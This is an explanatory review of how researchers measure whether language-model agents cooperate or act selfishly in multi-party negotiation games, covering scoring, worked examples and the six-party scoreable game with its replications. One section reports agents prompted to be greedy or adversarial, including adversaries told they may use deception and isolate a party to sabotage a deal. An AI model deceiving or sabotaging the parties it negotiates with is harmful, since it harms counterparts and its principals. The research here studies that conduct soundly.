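# Measuring whether language-model agents cooperate or act selfishly in multi-party negotiation games

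## Negotiation games in which agents share some goals and not others

In a negotiation game, several participants with their own goals try to agree on a single outcome that will bind them all. Business schools use such games to teach bargaining. Researchers now also run them with language-model agents, which are programs in which a model such as GPT or Claude reads instructions, writes messages to the other participants, and makes, accepts or refuses offers. The game's designer assigns points to every possible outcome, so researchers can calculate what each agent obtained and what the group could have obtained to judge whether the agents cooperated or acted selfishly.

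Judging whether an agent cooperates or acts selfishly requires a game in which the agents' interests partly coincide and partly conflict, called a *mixed-motive game*. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) places such games between cooperative settings, where all agents receive the same reward, and adversarial ones, where the rewards typically sum to zero. A selfish agent and a generous one would act alike if their rewards were identical, and cooperation can't increase a fixed total. Most realistic settings lie between these extremes, according to *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey by Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026).

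### Parties, issues and scores

Each participant is a *party*, which may represent a firm, a government department or a single person. In these experiments, a language model usually plays each party. The parties have one or more *issues* to settle, such as a salary or a building site. Each issue has a list of *options*, and a *deal* consists of one option for each issue. Each party has a private sheet listing the points each option is worth to it, and its *score* from a deal is normally the sum of its points for the options in that deal. A *scoreable game* is a role-play in which every option carries points for every party.

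The prompts in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) contain a typical score sheet. It lists five issues with four options each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible deals. The party holding the sheet can earn up to 44 points on the fourth issue, 26 on the second and 10 on each of the other three, for a maximum of 100. Two options on the first issue are both worth 10 points, so the party can switch between them without losing any. Moving from its best option to its second best on the fourth issue loses it 17 points. In each round, one party proposes a complete deal. If the proposal fails, no issue stays settled, and the talks continue until a deal passes or the fixed number of rounds runs out.

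A party that reaches no deal receives its *disagreement payoff*. Negotiation textbooks call this fallback a BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). A party's *acceptance threshold* is the lowest score at which it will accept a deal. The two numbers are often equal, because a party has no reason of its own to accept less than it would get by walking away. They are usually equal in the six-party scoreable game that Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues built in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023). A deal is *acceptable* when it meets the thresholds of as many parties as the rules require, which may be fewer than all of them.

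Raw scores are a poor guide to how well a party bargained, because parties differ in their disagreement payoffs, the scores they would get without a deal. A party's *gain*, its score minus its disagreement payoff, is more useful. A party that scores 80 with a disagreement payoff of 75 gains only 5, while one that scores 50 with a disagreement payoff of 30 gains 20. The *joint gain* is the sum of all the parties' gains.

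### Issues that divide, issues that unite, issues to trade

*Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a shared pizza to illustrate three kinds of negotiation issue. If Alice and Bob are both hungry, the number of slices each gets is a *distributive* issue, because each slice for her is one less for him. If both like cheese, the amount of cheese is a *compatible* issue. Issues are *integrative* when the parties weigh them differently. For example, if Alice is much hungrier than Bob, and Bob loves a thick crust while Alice only slightly prefers a thin one, Bob can give up slices in return for a thick crust.

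A teaching game about a job offer, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *New Recruit Negotiations* (2010), puts points on all three. These are the two ends of the scale for four of its issues:

| Issue | Option | Recruiter | Candidate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Salary | $60,000 | −6,000 | 0 |
| | $52,000 | 0 | −6,000 |
| Job assignment | Division A | 0 | 0 |
| | Division E | −2,400 | −2,400 |
| Starting date | 1 June | 1,600 | 0 |
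| | 1 August | 0 | 4,000 |
| Vacation | 30 days | 0 | 1,600 |
| | 10 days | 4,000 | 0 |

Salary is purely distributive, because the two scores add up to −6,000 whatever the figure. Both sides do best with Division A on the job assignment, though neither can see that on the other's sheet. They can both gain by trading the starting date against the vacation. If they split the difference on each, with a start on 1 July and 20 days of vacation, the recruiter gets 800 + 2,000 points and the candidate 2,000 + 800, so each has 2,800. If the recruiter instead gives way entirely on the date and the candidate entirely on the vacation, each has 4,000. Each side therefore scores 1,200 points less by meeting in the middle on both issues, even though doing so looks cooperative.

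Such a trade, which negotiators call logrolling, is possible only if the parties discuss the issues together. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) points out that parties that settle each issue independently cannot make tradeoffs between them. This is a good reason to require every proposal to be a complete deal. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School notes in its entry *integrative negotiation* that people in real negotiations can often turn an apparent conflict over one thing into a trade by bringing in another issue. Agents in a scoreable game cannot do this, because only the listed options carry points.

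Job offers are still a common setting for negotiation tests of language models. *PieArena* (2026) includes two job-offer negotiations, in which salaries and bonuses vary continuously and terms such as work location are chosen from a list. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a hiring manager and a candidate negotiate over distributive, compatible and integrative issues. Each side's score is the sum of its points across issues, so the difficulty comes from not knowing how the other side scores the issues.

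### Four ways to build in a shared goal

The simplest way to give the parties something in common is an option that everyone wants, like Division A above.

The designer can also penalize failure to agree. In the games of Davidson and colleagues, both agents receive a total payoff of zero if they fail to agree on even one issue, so they share an interest in reaching a deal even if their interests are opposed on every issue.

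Other games combine shared and private goals through a common resource. In a fishing game, for example, each crew gains by catching more, but every extra catch shrinks the stock that all the crews depend on. If every crew follows its private interest, they all end up worse off, an outcome known as the tragedy of the commons. The crews can negotiate quotas, but a crew may still profit from exceeding its quota afterwards. Scoreable games don't create this temptation because the deal itself determines the payoffs.

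Finally, the designer can write the shared goal into each party's payoff, by mixing a team payoff with a private one:

u = (1 − α) × private + α × shared

Here α runs from 0 to 1. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011), a player with α = 0 is entirely selfish and a player with α = 1 is entirely altruistic. The practical meaning of α depends on the shared part. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses social welfare, which in its plain form is the sum of everyone's payoffs, including the player's own. If x is the player's own payoff and y is the total of the others', the formula becomes (1 − α)x + α(x + y) = x + αy, so a point for someone else counts α times as much as a point for oneself.

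This ratio is the *concern weight*, w. It is 0 for pure self-interest, 1 for equal regard, and negative for spite. If the shared part is the sum, w = α, but if it is the average over n parties, w = α / (n(1 − α) + α). With three parties and α = 0.5, the average gives a concern weight of 0.25. Even at α = 1, the "altruist" counts its own points equally with everyone else's. The meaning of α also varies between papers. Hao and colleagues multiply the private part by α, so their α measures self-interest.

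*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) defines a game's "selfishness level" as the smallest share of social welfare that must be added to each player's payoff to make some best outcome for the group stable, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own choice. This level is a property of the game and doesn't measure how selfish the players are.

### Three parties and a building site

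In a small example game, parties A, B and C must choose a site (North, Middle or South) and decide whether to build jointly or separately. The site alone gives A, B and C, respectively, 80, 15 and 25 points at North; 45, 35 and 30 at Middle; and 35 each at South. Building jointly adds 20 points for every party at any site. A deal requires all three to accept. Without one, each party scores 30, which is also its threshold for accepting a deal.

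| Deal | Scores (A, B, C) | Gains (A, B, C) | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---:|
| North, jointly | 100, 35, 45 | 70, 5, 15 | 90 |
| Middle, jointly | 65, 55, 50 | 35, 25, 20 | 80 |
| South, jointly | 55, 55, 55 | 25, 25, 25 | 75 |
| North, separately | 80, 15, 25 | 50, −15, −5 | 30 |
| Middle, separately | 45, 35, 30 | 15, 5, 0 | 20 |
| South, separately | 35, 35, 35 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |

Whether to build jointly is the compatible issue, because every party scores 20 points more by building jointly, whatever the site. The parties conflict over the site. A does best at North and C at South, while B wants to avoid North and has no preference between Middle and South. The extra 20 points also give them more to conflict over, because without those points North would fall below the thresholds of B and C and could never be agreed. Five of the six deals are acceptable, including building separately at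 Middle, which exactly meets C's threshold.

The three joint deals are all *Pareto-efficient*, which means that no other deal makes one party better off and none worse off. A loses at least 20 points in any move away from North. From Middle, B loses 20 and C loses 5 in a move to North, and A loses 10 in a move to South. From South, C loses 5 in a move to Middle, and both B and C lose in a move to North. Each separate deal is worse for all three parties than the joint deal at the same site. The efficient deals form the *Pareto front*.

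Efficiency therefore settles only one of the two issues. The other, the choice of site, requires a further standard, such as the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains.

The disagreement payoff affects which deals are acceptable as much as the sites do. Raising it from 30 to 50 rules out North and leaves only the joint deals at Middle and South. At 60 no deal is acceptable, so three reasonable agents would end without an agreement. An observer who counted only agreements would record that outcome as a failure to cooperate.

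### What "cooperative" can mean

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that measures of success and optimality need careful interpretation in mixed-motive settings. One difficulty is that "cooperative" has four different meanings.

Cooperation can mean reaching agreement, and selfishness can mean holding out or walking away when a deal would have left everyone better off. Agreements are easy to count, but the count reveals little about their quality, since building separately at South, for 5 points each, is as much an agreement as any of the joint deals. When Davidson and colleagues had models from 2023 negotiate against copies of themselves over a single compatible issue, Claude 2 agreed in 75% of games and GPT-4 in 58%. In the games that ended in agreement, however, GPT-4 obtained 99% of the available payoff and Claude 2 obtained 61%. Which model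 was more cooperative therefore depends on whether one measures the agreement rate or the payoff from agreements.

Cooperation can also be defined by payoffs instead of agreements, as enlarging the joint gain, which the MIT OpenCourseWare slides call "creating value" as opposed to claiming it. Selfishness is then taking points when the others lose more than the taker gains. By this measure, North jointly is the most cooperative deal, with a joint gain of 90 points. Awkwardly, B counts as selfish if it refuses that deal, in which A gets 70 points, and holds out for Middle, because this raises B's own gain from 5 to 25 but lowers the joint gain by 10.

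If the goal is instead to divide the gain evenly, South becomes the cooperative choice and A's demand for North becomes selfish, because North would give A more than three quarters of the joint gain. Xu and colleagues object to total welfare as a goal on the same grounds. In their example, maximizing total welfare would require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses.

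In the remaining sense, cooperation means caring about the others' gains, and selfishness means giving them zero weight. A deal does not show this motive directly. If the joint gain is the shared part of the mixed formula, A's payoff is 70 + 20α at North, 35 + 45α at Middle and 25 + 50α at South. North is highest for every α from 0 to 1, so A demands North whether it cares only for itself or only for the total. B's choice does depend on α, because B prefers Middle when α is below 2/3 but would rather accept 5 points at North for a higher total when α is above 2/3.

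Agents can also make deals for selfish reasons. In *Cooperate to Compete*, a game by O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), players negotiate in private while racing to be the first to achieve a secret objective. An agent that keeps its bargains may do so only because it needs help to win. In *Negotiating Deals*, which covers research on human bargaining, De Dreu (2014) similarly distinguishes the value that an agreement creates from the negotiators' concern for themselves and others. Greater concern for the whole group also does not guarantee that the group does better. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) found in experiments with learning agents that a population could earn over 30% more when its members partly pursued personal or small-group goals instead of goals shared by all.

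### Agents that bargain for someone else

These distinctions matter in practice because agents have begun to bargain for different principals, the people or firms they represent. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran *Project Deal*, a marketplace where Claude agents represented its employees as both buyers and sellers. The agents of 69 employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, as Mint reported in *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace*. Participants whose agent ran on the smaller of two models got worse deals and did not seem to notice.

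A principal mainly needs to know whether the agent advances the principal's interests, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) argues for firms that delegate procurement. An agent may create value, transfer it to the other side, or destroy it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than none, and an automated agent can repeat the same mistake with many suppliers. In the building game, B's owner would want an agent that resists North, whereas somebody responsible for all three parties might want North or South. Instructions may give an owner only limited control over how the agent negotiates. When Anthropic re-ran the trading floors of a later experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

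## The six-party scoreable game and its compromising, greedy and adversarial agents

Abdelnabi and colleagues used their six-party game, released in 2023 and presented at NeurIPS in 2024, to test how far instructions shape an agent's bargaining. They kept a party's score sheet fixed and varied the motive in its prompt, telling some agents to compromise, some to be greedy and some to sabotage the talks, and then compared the deals. Because the researchers assign the motives, they know in advance which agents ought to look selfish. They can therefore check whether a measure separates these agents before using it on agents whose motives are unknown.

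### A teaching exercise about a port

The game adapts Harborco, a classroom role-play that an MIT OpenCourseWare reading list credits to Denise Madigan, Thomas Weeks and Lawrence Susskind. In *Scorable Games*, Susskind (1985) describes six parties negotiating over whether and how to build a deepwater port, with the most credit given for a settlement among all six. Points let a teacher compare groups that played the same game. Students can also use them to check how far their deal is from the Pareto front, which is an important teaching tool according to the Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Using Scorable Simulations in Negotiation Training*.

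The game's setup in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Related Resources* calls for twelve people, two to a role, with at least two hours of negotiation and a manager who holds periodic votes. Even so, very few groups reach a deal among all six parties. According to the teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare, players tend to form coalitions, especially ones that block a deal.

### Six parties, five issues and 720 deals

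In the language-model version, a company wants to build a harbor sports park with money from a government ministry. The other parties are an environmental group, a labor union, the local mayor and a group of other cities that expect to lose tourists. The five issues are the public funding (four options), the location of the buildings (three), the environmental impact (three), the compensation for the other cities (five) and the union's share of the jobs (four), which gives 720 possible deals.

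A party can score at most 100 points, and the thresholds range from 30 for the mayor to 65 for the ministry. A deal is acceptable if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry. These two have a veto, while a deal can pass over the objection of any one of the other four. The company earns 10 bonus points if all six accept. Abdelnabi and colleagues count 55 acceptable deals, 12 of which meet all six thresholds. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) counted 77 acceptable deals after correcting the code.

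A reworded version of the game moves the project to Aberdeen and keeps the same scores. Its score sheets give the following results for four deals:

| Party | Threshold | Company's ideal | Mixed site | Onshore | Onshore, improved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Company | 55 | 100 | 64 | 56 | 49 |
| Ministry | 65 | 19 | 76 | 70 | 75 |
| Other cities | 31 | 0 | 48 | 54 | 54 |
| Environmental group | 50 | 0 | 47 | 70 | 100 |
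| Mayor | 30 | 76 | 62 | 54 | 46 |
| Union | 50 | 45 | 71 | 51 | 51 |
| Average | | 40.0 | 61.3 | 59.2 | 62.5 |

The company's ideal deal combines a £2 billion grant with offshore building, some environmental harm, no compensation and no preference for union workers. The other three deals all have a £1.5 billion grant, £200 million in compensation and equal numbers of union and non-union workers. The "mixed site" deal allows a few offshore buildings, and the "onshore" deal allows almost none. Both preserve the existing ecological balance. The last deal is also onshore but requires the company to improve the environment.

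The mixed site is acceptable because five parties, including the company and the ministry, reach their thresholds, though the environmental group falls 3 points short. Moving the buildings onshore satisfies all six, but it lowers the average score and leaves the company and the union only 1 point above their thresholds. The company scores 64 at the mixed site and 56 onshore, but a 10-point bonus raises its onshore score to 66, so it has a selfish reason to include the environmental group.

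### Twenty-four turns and one final proposal

The company opens by proposing its ideal deal. All six agents then speak in a random order over four rounds, for 24 turns in total. On its turn, an agent reads its score sheet, the rules and the last six public messages. It reasons on a private scratchpad, then writes two or three public sentences supporting an earlier deal or proposing a new one. Except on its last turn, it also writes itself a private plan. It may tell the others which options matter to it but must not reveal its points.

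After the last turn, the company alone proposes the final deal. If that deal is not acceptable, the parties receive their disagreement payoffs. As García and colleagues point out, the program counts a party as accepting whenever the deal meets its threshold. The other five agents do not vote, so they can affect the outcome only by persuading the company.

This rule removes one kind of selfish behavior from the game. In the building game from the previous section, B could refuse North and hold out for Middle. Under automatic voting, B would have to accept North because its score there is above its threshold, so A could choose North if it made the final proposal.

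### Motives as weights

Abdelnabi and colleagues model each motive as a set of weights. Among the deals above its own threshold, an agent looks for the deal d that maximizes

f(d) = a × S(d) + Σ bⱼ × Ŝⱼ(d)

S(d) is the agent's own score, Ŝⱼ(d) is its estimate of party j's score, and the sum runs over the other five parties. The agent weights its own score by a and party j's by bⱼ, so its concern weight for party j is bⱼ / a.

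For a *compromising* agent, a is no larger than the smallest bⱼ, so its concern weight for every other party is at least 1. An agent that values everyone's points equally only just meets this standard. For a *greedy* agent, a is far larger than any bⱼ, so its concern weights are close to 0. An *adversarial* agent also puts most weight on its own score, but gives negative weight to a party it targets.

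These definitions set ranges rather than exact values, so agents in the same role may want different deals. In the building game, a compromising A would propose North with a concern weight of 1, Middle with 1.5 and South with 3. A greedy A would also propose North, so A's proposals reveal less about its role than C's do. A greedy C would ask for South, while a compromising C would ask for North.

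An agent that wants to help the other parties may still propose a deal that hurts them if it misjudges what they value. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked agents to guess each party's favorite option on every issue before the talks began. GPT-4 was right 61% of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 42% of the time.

The adversary has different weights and a different payoff if the talks fail. It then receives 150 points, more than any deal can give it. A purely self-interested agent with that payoff would also try to prevent a deal, so an adversary's sabotage is not evidence of spite. Compromising and greedy agents have the same disagreement payoff, so comparing them is cleaner.

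### The same motives in words

The agents never see the formula or any numerical weights. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe each agent's motive in ordinary language and repeat it every turn. They tell compromising agents to seek a balanced agreement, be flexible and empathize with the other parties. They tell greedy agents to maximize their own score by any negotiation tactic and give little weight to others' preferences, but to avoid ruining the deal. They tell the adversary that the project is unfair to it, that it may use deception, and that it can block a deal by isolating one other party. The adversary chooses that party itself in the untargeted version and is given one in the targeted version. No prompt recommends a particular deal or reveals the other agents' motives.

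The prompts also give the agents different reasoning instructions. A compromising agent must add up its points and consider what the others may prefer before proposing a deal, while a greedy agent only has to write down its observations and make a plan. Some of the difference between the roles could therefore come from the reasoning steps.

The steps agents had to follow before proposing a deal had large effects, even when every agent was told to compromise. When GPT-4 agents had to calculate their scores for earlier deals and list three candidate deals before choosing one, only 15% of games ended in an acceptable deal. The figure was 45% without the list of candidates and 81% without either step. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that listing candidates led even these cooperative agents to favor deals that scored higher for themselves.

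### What the benchmark measures

An agent's *own score* is the number of points its proposal would give it. The *collective score* is the average number of points the same proposal would give all six parties. Both scores describe what an agent proposes, even if the talks end in a different deal.

*Final success* is the percentage of games in which the company's last proposal is acceptable, and a stricter version counts only deals acceptable to all six parties. *Any success* also includes games in which the company proposed an acceptable deal earlier but not at the end. *Wrong deals* are proposals that give the proposer less than its own threshold. They are mostly a sign of arithmetic errors, since the instructions for all three roles require the agent to stay above that threshold. Abdelnabi and colleagues also had GPT-4 check how often public messages leaked private scores.

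If the agents follow their roles, a compromising agent should have the lowest own score and a high collective score. A greedy agent should have a higher own score, but its collective score should remain fairly high because it is still trying to reach a deal. An adversarial agent should have a high own score and a low collective score. If it targets a particular party, its proposals should be particularly bad for that party.

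The collective score is an imperfect measure of concern for others because it includes the proposer's own score. Suppose the environmental group rejects the onshore deal and also demands environmental improvements. Its own score rises from 70 to 100, while the average for the other five parties falls from 57 to 55. The collective score still rises from 59.2 to 62.5, so a greedy demand can look better for the group than a more modest one.

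### GPT-4 in the three roles

GPT-4 produced the expected pattern when it played the environmental group in each role, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-4's proposals also followed its score sheet. It seldom backed the strongest environmental protections when it played the company, and almost never backed the weakest when it played the environmental group. It is therefore unlikely that GPT-4 was just expressing a general preference for protecting the environment.

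Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each variant 20 times with a model from 2023. When all six agents were compromising, 81% of games ended in an acceptable deal. That share fell to 57% when the environmental group was greedy and to 27% when the company was greedy. When the environmental group was adversarial, the share was 63% in the untargeted version and 58% in the targeted one.

A greedy agent did the most damage when it played the company, because the company makes the final proposal. It kept its own score high and made fewer concessions, so it often failed to satisfy enough of the other parties.

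A greedy environmental group affected the talks less directly. It has no points at stake on funding, compensation or jobs, so it can concede all three without losing points. In one game it offered to support the others on those issues in return for environmental improvements, much like the trades that negotiation courses teach. The compromising agents sometimes conceded too much, which can make a deal fail. In one game with a greedy agent, the company's agent ended by proposing the "onshore, improved" deal, even though it had calculated that it would get 49 points, 6 below its threshold. The unanimity bonus would raise its score to 59, but without the bonus the deal fails.

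The adversarial results are harder to compare with the 81%. An adversary that earns 150 points from failure will not accept any deal, so success requires all five other parties to reach their thresholds. With six compromising agents, a deal can succeed even if one of the four parties without a veto falls short. This stricter condition may explain some of the drop. Abdelnabi and colleagues also saw agents side with the majority against the untargeted adversary when its proposals stood out. Targeting a particular party worked better, especially when the adversary's demands suited the company and the ministry. The targeted party scored less in the final deal.

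Compromising agents can also have low success rates, so a low rate alone is not enough to identify greed. When Abdelnabi and colleagues changed the thresholds so that only 17 deals were acceptable, compromising GPT-4 agents succeeded in 30% of games, probably because the game was harder. That is close to the 27% for a greedy company in the original game. Compromising GPT-3.5 agents succeeded in only 20% of the original games, probably because of poor arithmetic, and 19% of their proposals were wrong deals.

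### The roles in later models

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the role experiments with two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an acceptable deal, with 20 games per variant for the two newer models. The GPT-4 figure for "all greedy" is the one Carrasco Pollo and colleagues attribute to the original study.

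| Variant | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All compromising | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Environmental group greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Company greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Mayor and union greedy | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| All greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| Untargeted adversary | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Targeted adversary | 58 | 70 | 85 |

A greedy company lowered the success rate of all three models. Making every agent greedy also lowered it. The drop was very sharp for Qwen2.5-72B, but for GPT-4o mini it was from 55% to 50%, or one game in 20.

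The greedy environmental group had the opposite effect from the one in the original study. The number of successful games rose from 11 to 16 with GPT-4o mini and from 17 to 19 with Qwen2.5-72B. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other agents may have made concessions earlier or formed broader coalitions. Given the score sheets, it is also possible that a party with two firm demands and no interest in the other three issues is easy to accommodate. The higher success rate doesn't mean that the environmental group became less greedy, since its score in the last round was about 13 points above the group average with GPT-4o mini and about 25 above it with Qwen2.5-72B.

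Adversaries did not reduce the success rate in this replication, and GPT-4o mini's games produced more agreements with either kind of adversary. The two studies may have counted success differently. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues report that 5% of GPT-4o mini's games with a targeted adversary ended in a deal that suited all six parties. Such a deal would be impossible if the adversary held out for more than 100 points.

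Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that models become greedy or adversarial when prompted, and that this harms the group. Their scores support the first claim, but the agreement rates support the second mainly when the company or every agent is greedy. Most of the other variants had agreement rates at least as high as the compromising game's.

García and colleagues ran a smaller replication, with 10 games per variant. In the greedy variant, success fell from 70% to 0% with GPT-4o mini and from 100% to 30% with the smaller Qwen2.5-32B. They do not identify the greedy parties, so these figures could reflect a greedy company. Adversarial agents again made little difference, with success rates between 70% and 100%. García and colleagues suspect that the company's agent responds little to what the others say, which could explain this result.

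Even in the compromising game, results for the same model differed between replications. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 55% of games in one replication and in 70% or 80% in the other, depending on the reasoning steps in the prompt. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that such results are sensitive to the model and the setup, and gives this as a reason for running its own negotiation protocol on two models.

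In their replication, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also tested two newer models in the compromising game. Both were smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The two models succeeded in 95% and 90% of games, and reached deals that suited all six parties in 55% and 65%, compared with 33% for GPT-4. The researchers did not test these models in the greedy and adversarial roles.

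### Agents without an assigned motive

Every agent in these experiments, including the compromising ones, receives a motive from its prompt. The compromising agents' basic instructions describe them as "very open to any compromise", and the advice about balance and empathy is repeated on each turn. The 81% success rate therefore comes from agents told to cooperate and does not measure how cooperative GPT-4 is by default.

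The role experiments test whether a model can act out an assigned motive. GPT-4 could, at least when it played the environmental group. The experiments don't show how GPT-4 would bargain if it were given only a score sheet and the rules, with no advice on how to treat the other parties.

Researchers could add that condition simply by shortening the prompt, then compare the agent's own and collective scores with those of the greedy and compromising agents. The comparison would be most informative for a party like the environmental group, whose demands change with its role.

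## What agreement rates and payoffs reveal

To compare an agent that has no assigned motive with greedy and compromising ones, researchers must express its deals as numbers. The own and collective scores in the six-party game use raw points, but gains allow a fairer comparison between parties.

### From a deal to a number

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of games that end in a deal. It captures cooperation only in the sense of reaching agreement. The other common measures use payoffs. If party i scores sᵢ from a deal and has a disagreement payoff of dᵢ, they are:

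- own gain: gᵢ = sᵢ − dᵢ
- joint gain: G = Σ gᵢ, summed over all parties
- share of the largest possible joint gain: G / Gmax, where Gmax is the highest joint gain of any acceptable deal
- own share of the joint gain: gᵢ / G

Joint gain captures cooperation as creating value, and dividing it by the maximum makes games of different sizes comparable. The own share describes how the parties divided that value. Own gain tells a principal how well its agent did, but a high figure is compatible with both cooperation and selfishness. For party A in the building game, the five acceptable deals give these results:

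| Deal | A's gain | Joint gain | Share of largest joint gain | A's share of joint gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| North, jointly | 70 | 90 | 100% | 78% |
| Middle, jointly | 35 | 80 | 89% | 44% |
| South, jointly | 25 | 75 | 83% | 33% |
| Middle, separately | 15 | 20 | 22% | 75% |
| South, separately | 5 | 15 | 17% | 33% |

A's share is nearly as high when the parties build separately at Middle as when they build jointly at North, although A gains 15 points in the first case and 70 in the second. A party's share of the joint gain also isn't meaningful when some parties lose. For example, building separately at North would give A 50 points of a joint gain of 30, or 167%.

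A weakness of joint gain is that it treats a point as worth the same to every party. If the designer halved all of A's points, including its disagreement payoff, A would still rank the deals in the same order, but the joint gain at North would fall to 55, while Middle and South would tie at 62.5. The deal that looks most cooperative therefore depends partly on how the designer scaled the score sheets.

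### Creating points and taking them

A party can raise its own gain by enlarging the total or by taking from the others. If the parties plan to build separately at Middle and A persuades them to build jointly, each of the three gains 20 points. If A then gets the site moved to North, it gains another 35 points while B and C lose 25 between them. A's own gain and the joint gain rise both times, so neither figure alone distinguishes the two changes. Subtracting A's gain from the joint gain gives the combined gain of B and C, which rises from 5 to 45 with the first change and falls to 20 with the second.

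*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Deal or No Deal, a game in which two agents divide items that they value differently, and reports their combined score as a percentage of the highest possible total. In its example, the agents divide one book, two hats and two balls. The first agent values each ball at 4 points, each hat at 1 and the book at 0, while the second values the book at 6 and each hat or ball at 1. Their combined score is highest, at 9 + 7 = 16 points, if the first agent takes both balls and one hat and the second takes the rest. Moving one ball to the second agent would reduce the total to 5 + 8 = 13, or 81% of the maximum. The prompt in this version tells both agents to maximize the sum of their scores, so a high percentage shows skill at a cooperative task but reveals little about what the agents would do without that instruction.

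Some payoff measures can't show whether agents gain jointly. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, exchange resources in English and three Indian languages. Each agent's payoff was the number of items it ended up with. Trading doesn't add items, so the two average payoffs sum to 60 in every language. The agents exchanged about 16 items per game in English and almost 19 in the other languages, but this payoff can't show whether the extra trades helped anyone.

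Self-play also hides how much a model takes from its opponents, because a model that bargains with a copy of itself over a distributive issue always averages half the total payoff from agreements. Davidson and colleagues therefore added cross-play, in which different models negotiate with each other. In single-issue competitive games against other models from 2023 that ended in agreement, GPT-3.5 obtained 61% of the payoff and GPT-4 obtained 46%.

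Self-play can still show whether a model finds trades. In Davidson and colleagues' games with two integrative issues, an average payoff above 0.5 means the agents found a trade. In the games without a compatible issue, five of the six 2023 models averaged only 0.52 to 0.56 when they reached agreement, and the sixth averaged 0.45. GPT-4 reached agreement in only 5% of these games.

Newer models do much better in Deal or No Deal, which also rewards such trades. Hakimov and colleagues report that with reasoning on, Claude 4 scored 94.4 out of 100 in the English version and GPT-5 scored 87.9. GPT-5 scored only 32.3 with reasoning off. These scores combine deal quality with the share of games the agents completed according to the rules, so a low score can come from badly formatted proposals as well as poor bargaining.

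### When the talks fail

A party's average gain over all games equals the agreement rate multiplied by its average gain in the games that end in agreement. Reporting only the second factor makes hard bargainers look more successful than they are. Suppose one version of A always demands North and gets it in 40% of games, while another always settles for Middle. In games that end in agreement, the first averages 70 points and the second 35. Over all games, the first averages 28 because its demands prevent agreement in the other 60%, while the second still averages 35.

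Counting each failure as a gain of zero corrects this, but it can give a stubborn agent and a clumsy one the same score. A third version of A might be willing to accept Middle but garble its acceptance in one game out of five, and it would also average 28 points. Readers can tell the two agents apart only if researchers report both the agreement rate and the average gain per agreement. The stubborn agent reaches agreement in 40% of games and averages 70 points when it does, while the clumsy one reaches agreement in 80% and averages 35.

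The zero recorded for a failed negotiation must also be a gain over the disagreement payoff, not a raw score. In the building game, A still gets its disagreement payoff of 30 if negotiation fails, so a raw score of 0 would exaggerate what A loses by walking away.

Davidson and colleagues report payoffs both with and without failed negotiations. When two copies of GPT-4 negotiated over a single compatible issue, their payoff was a near-perfect 0.99 in agreements but 0.57 once failures counted as zero. GPT-3.5's payoff was similar, at 0.54 with failures counted, because it agreed more often but on worse terms. Both sides want the same option in this game, so tough bargaining is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's failures.

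The agreement rate depends on what counts as an agreement. Davidson and colleagues recorded a "soft" agreement when the two agents' private notes matched, and a "hard" one if both agents also used a fixed phrase to confirm it. Across all self-play games, Claude 2 had the highest soft rate, at 61%, but its hard rate was 26%. GPT-3.5 had the highest hard rate, at 40%, and a soft rate of 46%.

### Deals that should have failed

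In a game with no acceptable deal, such as the building game with disagreement payoffs of 60, any agreement is a mistake. If an agreement rate combines such games with ordinary ones, agents can raise their score by accepting anything.

A party that mistakenly accepts a deal below its threshold can look generous. Suppose B adds up its points wrongly and agrees to build separately at North. B loses 15 points, C loses 5 and A gains 50. The payoffs are the same as if B had deliberately given up points for a joint gain of 30, and a B with a concern weight above 1/3 would prefer this deal to none. But if B's instructions forbid it to go below its threshold, as they do in the six-party game, accepting is an error no matter who benefits. Researchers should count such deals separately before interpreting a party's low gains as concern for others.

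### Thirteen models against a scripted counterpart

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these outcomes using a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. A language model plays a buyer or a seller and haggles over one price with a computer program. At the start of each game, the program draws a limit price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed formulas then set the probabilities that it accepts, makes a counteroffer or walks away. A separate language model puts the program's moves into words but cannot change them.

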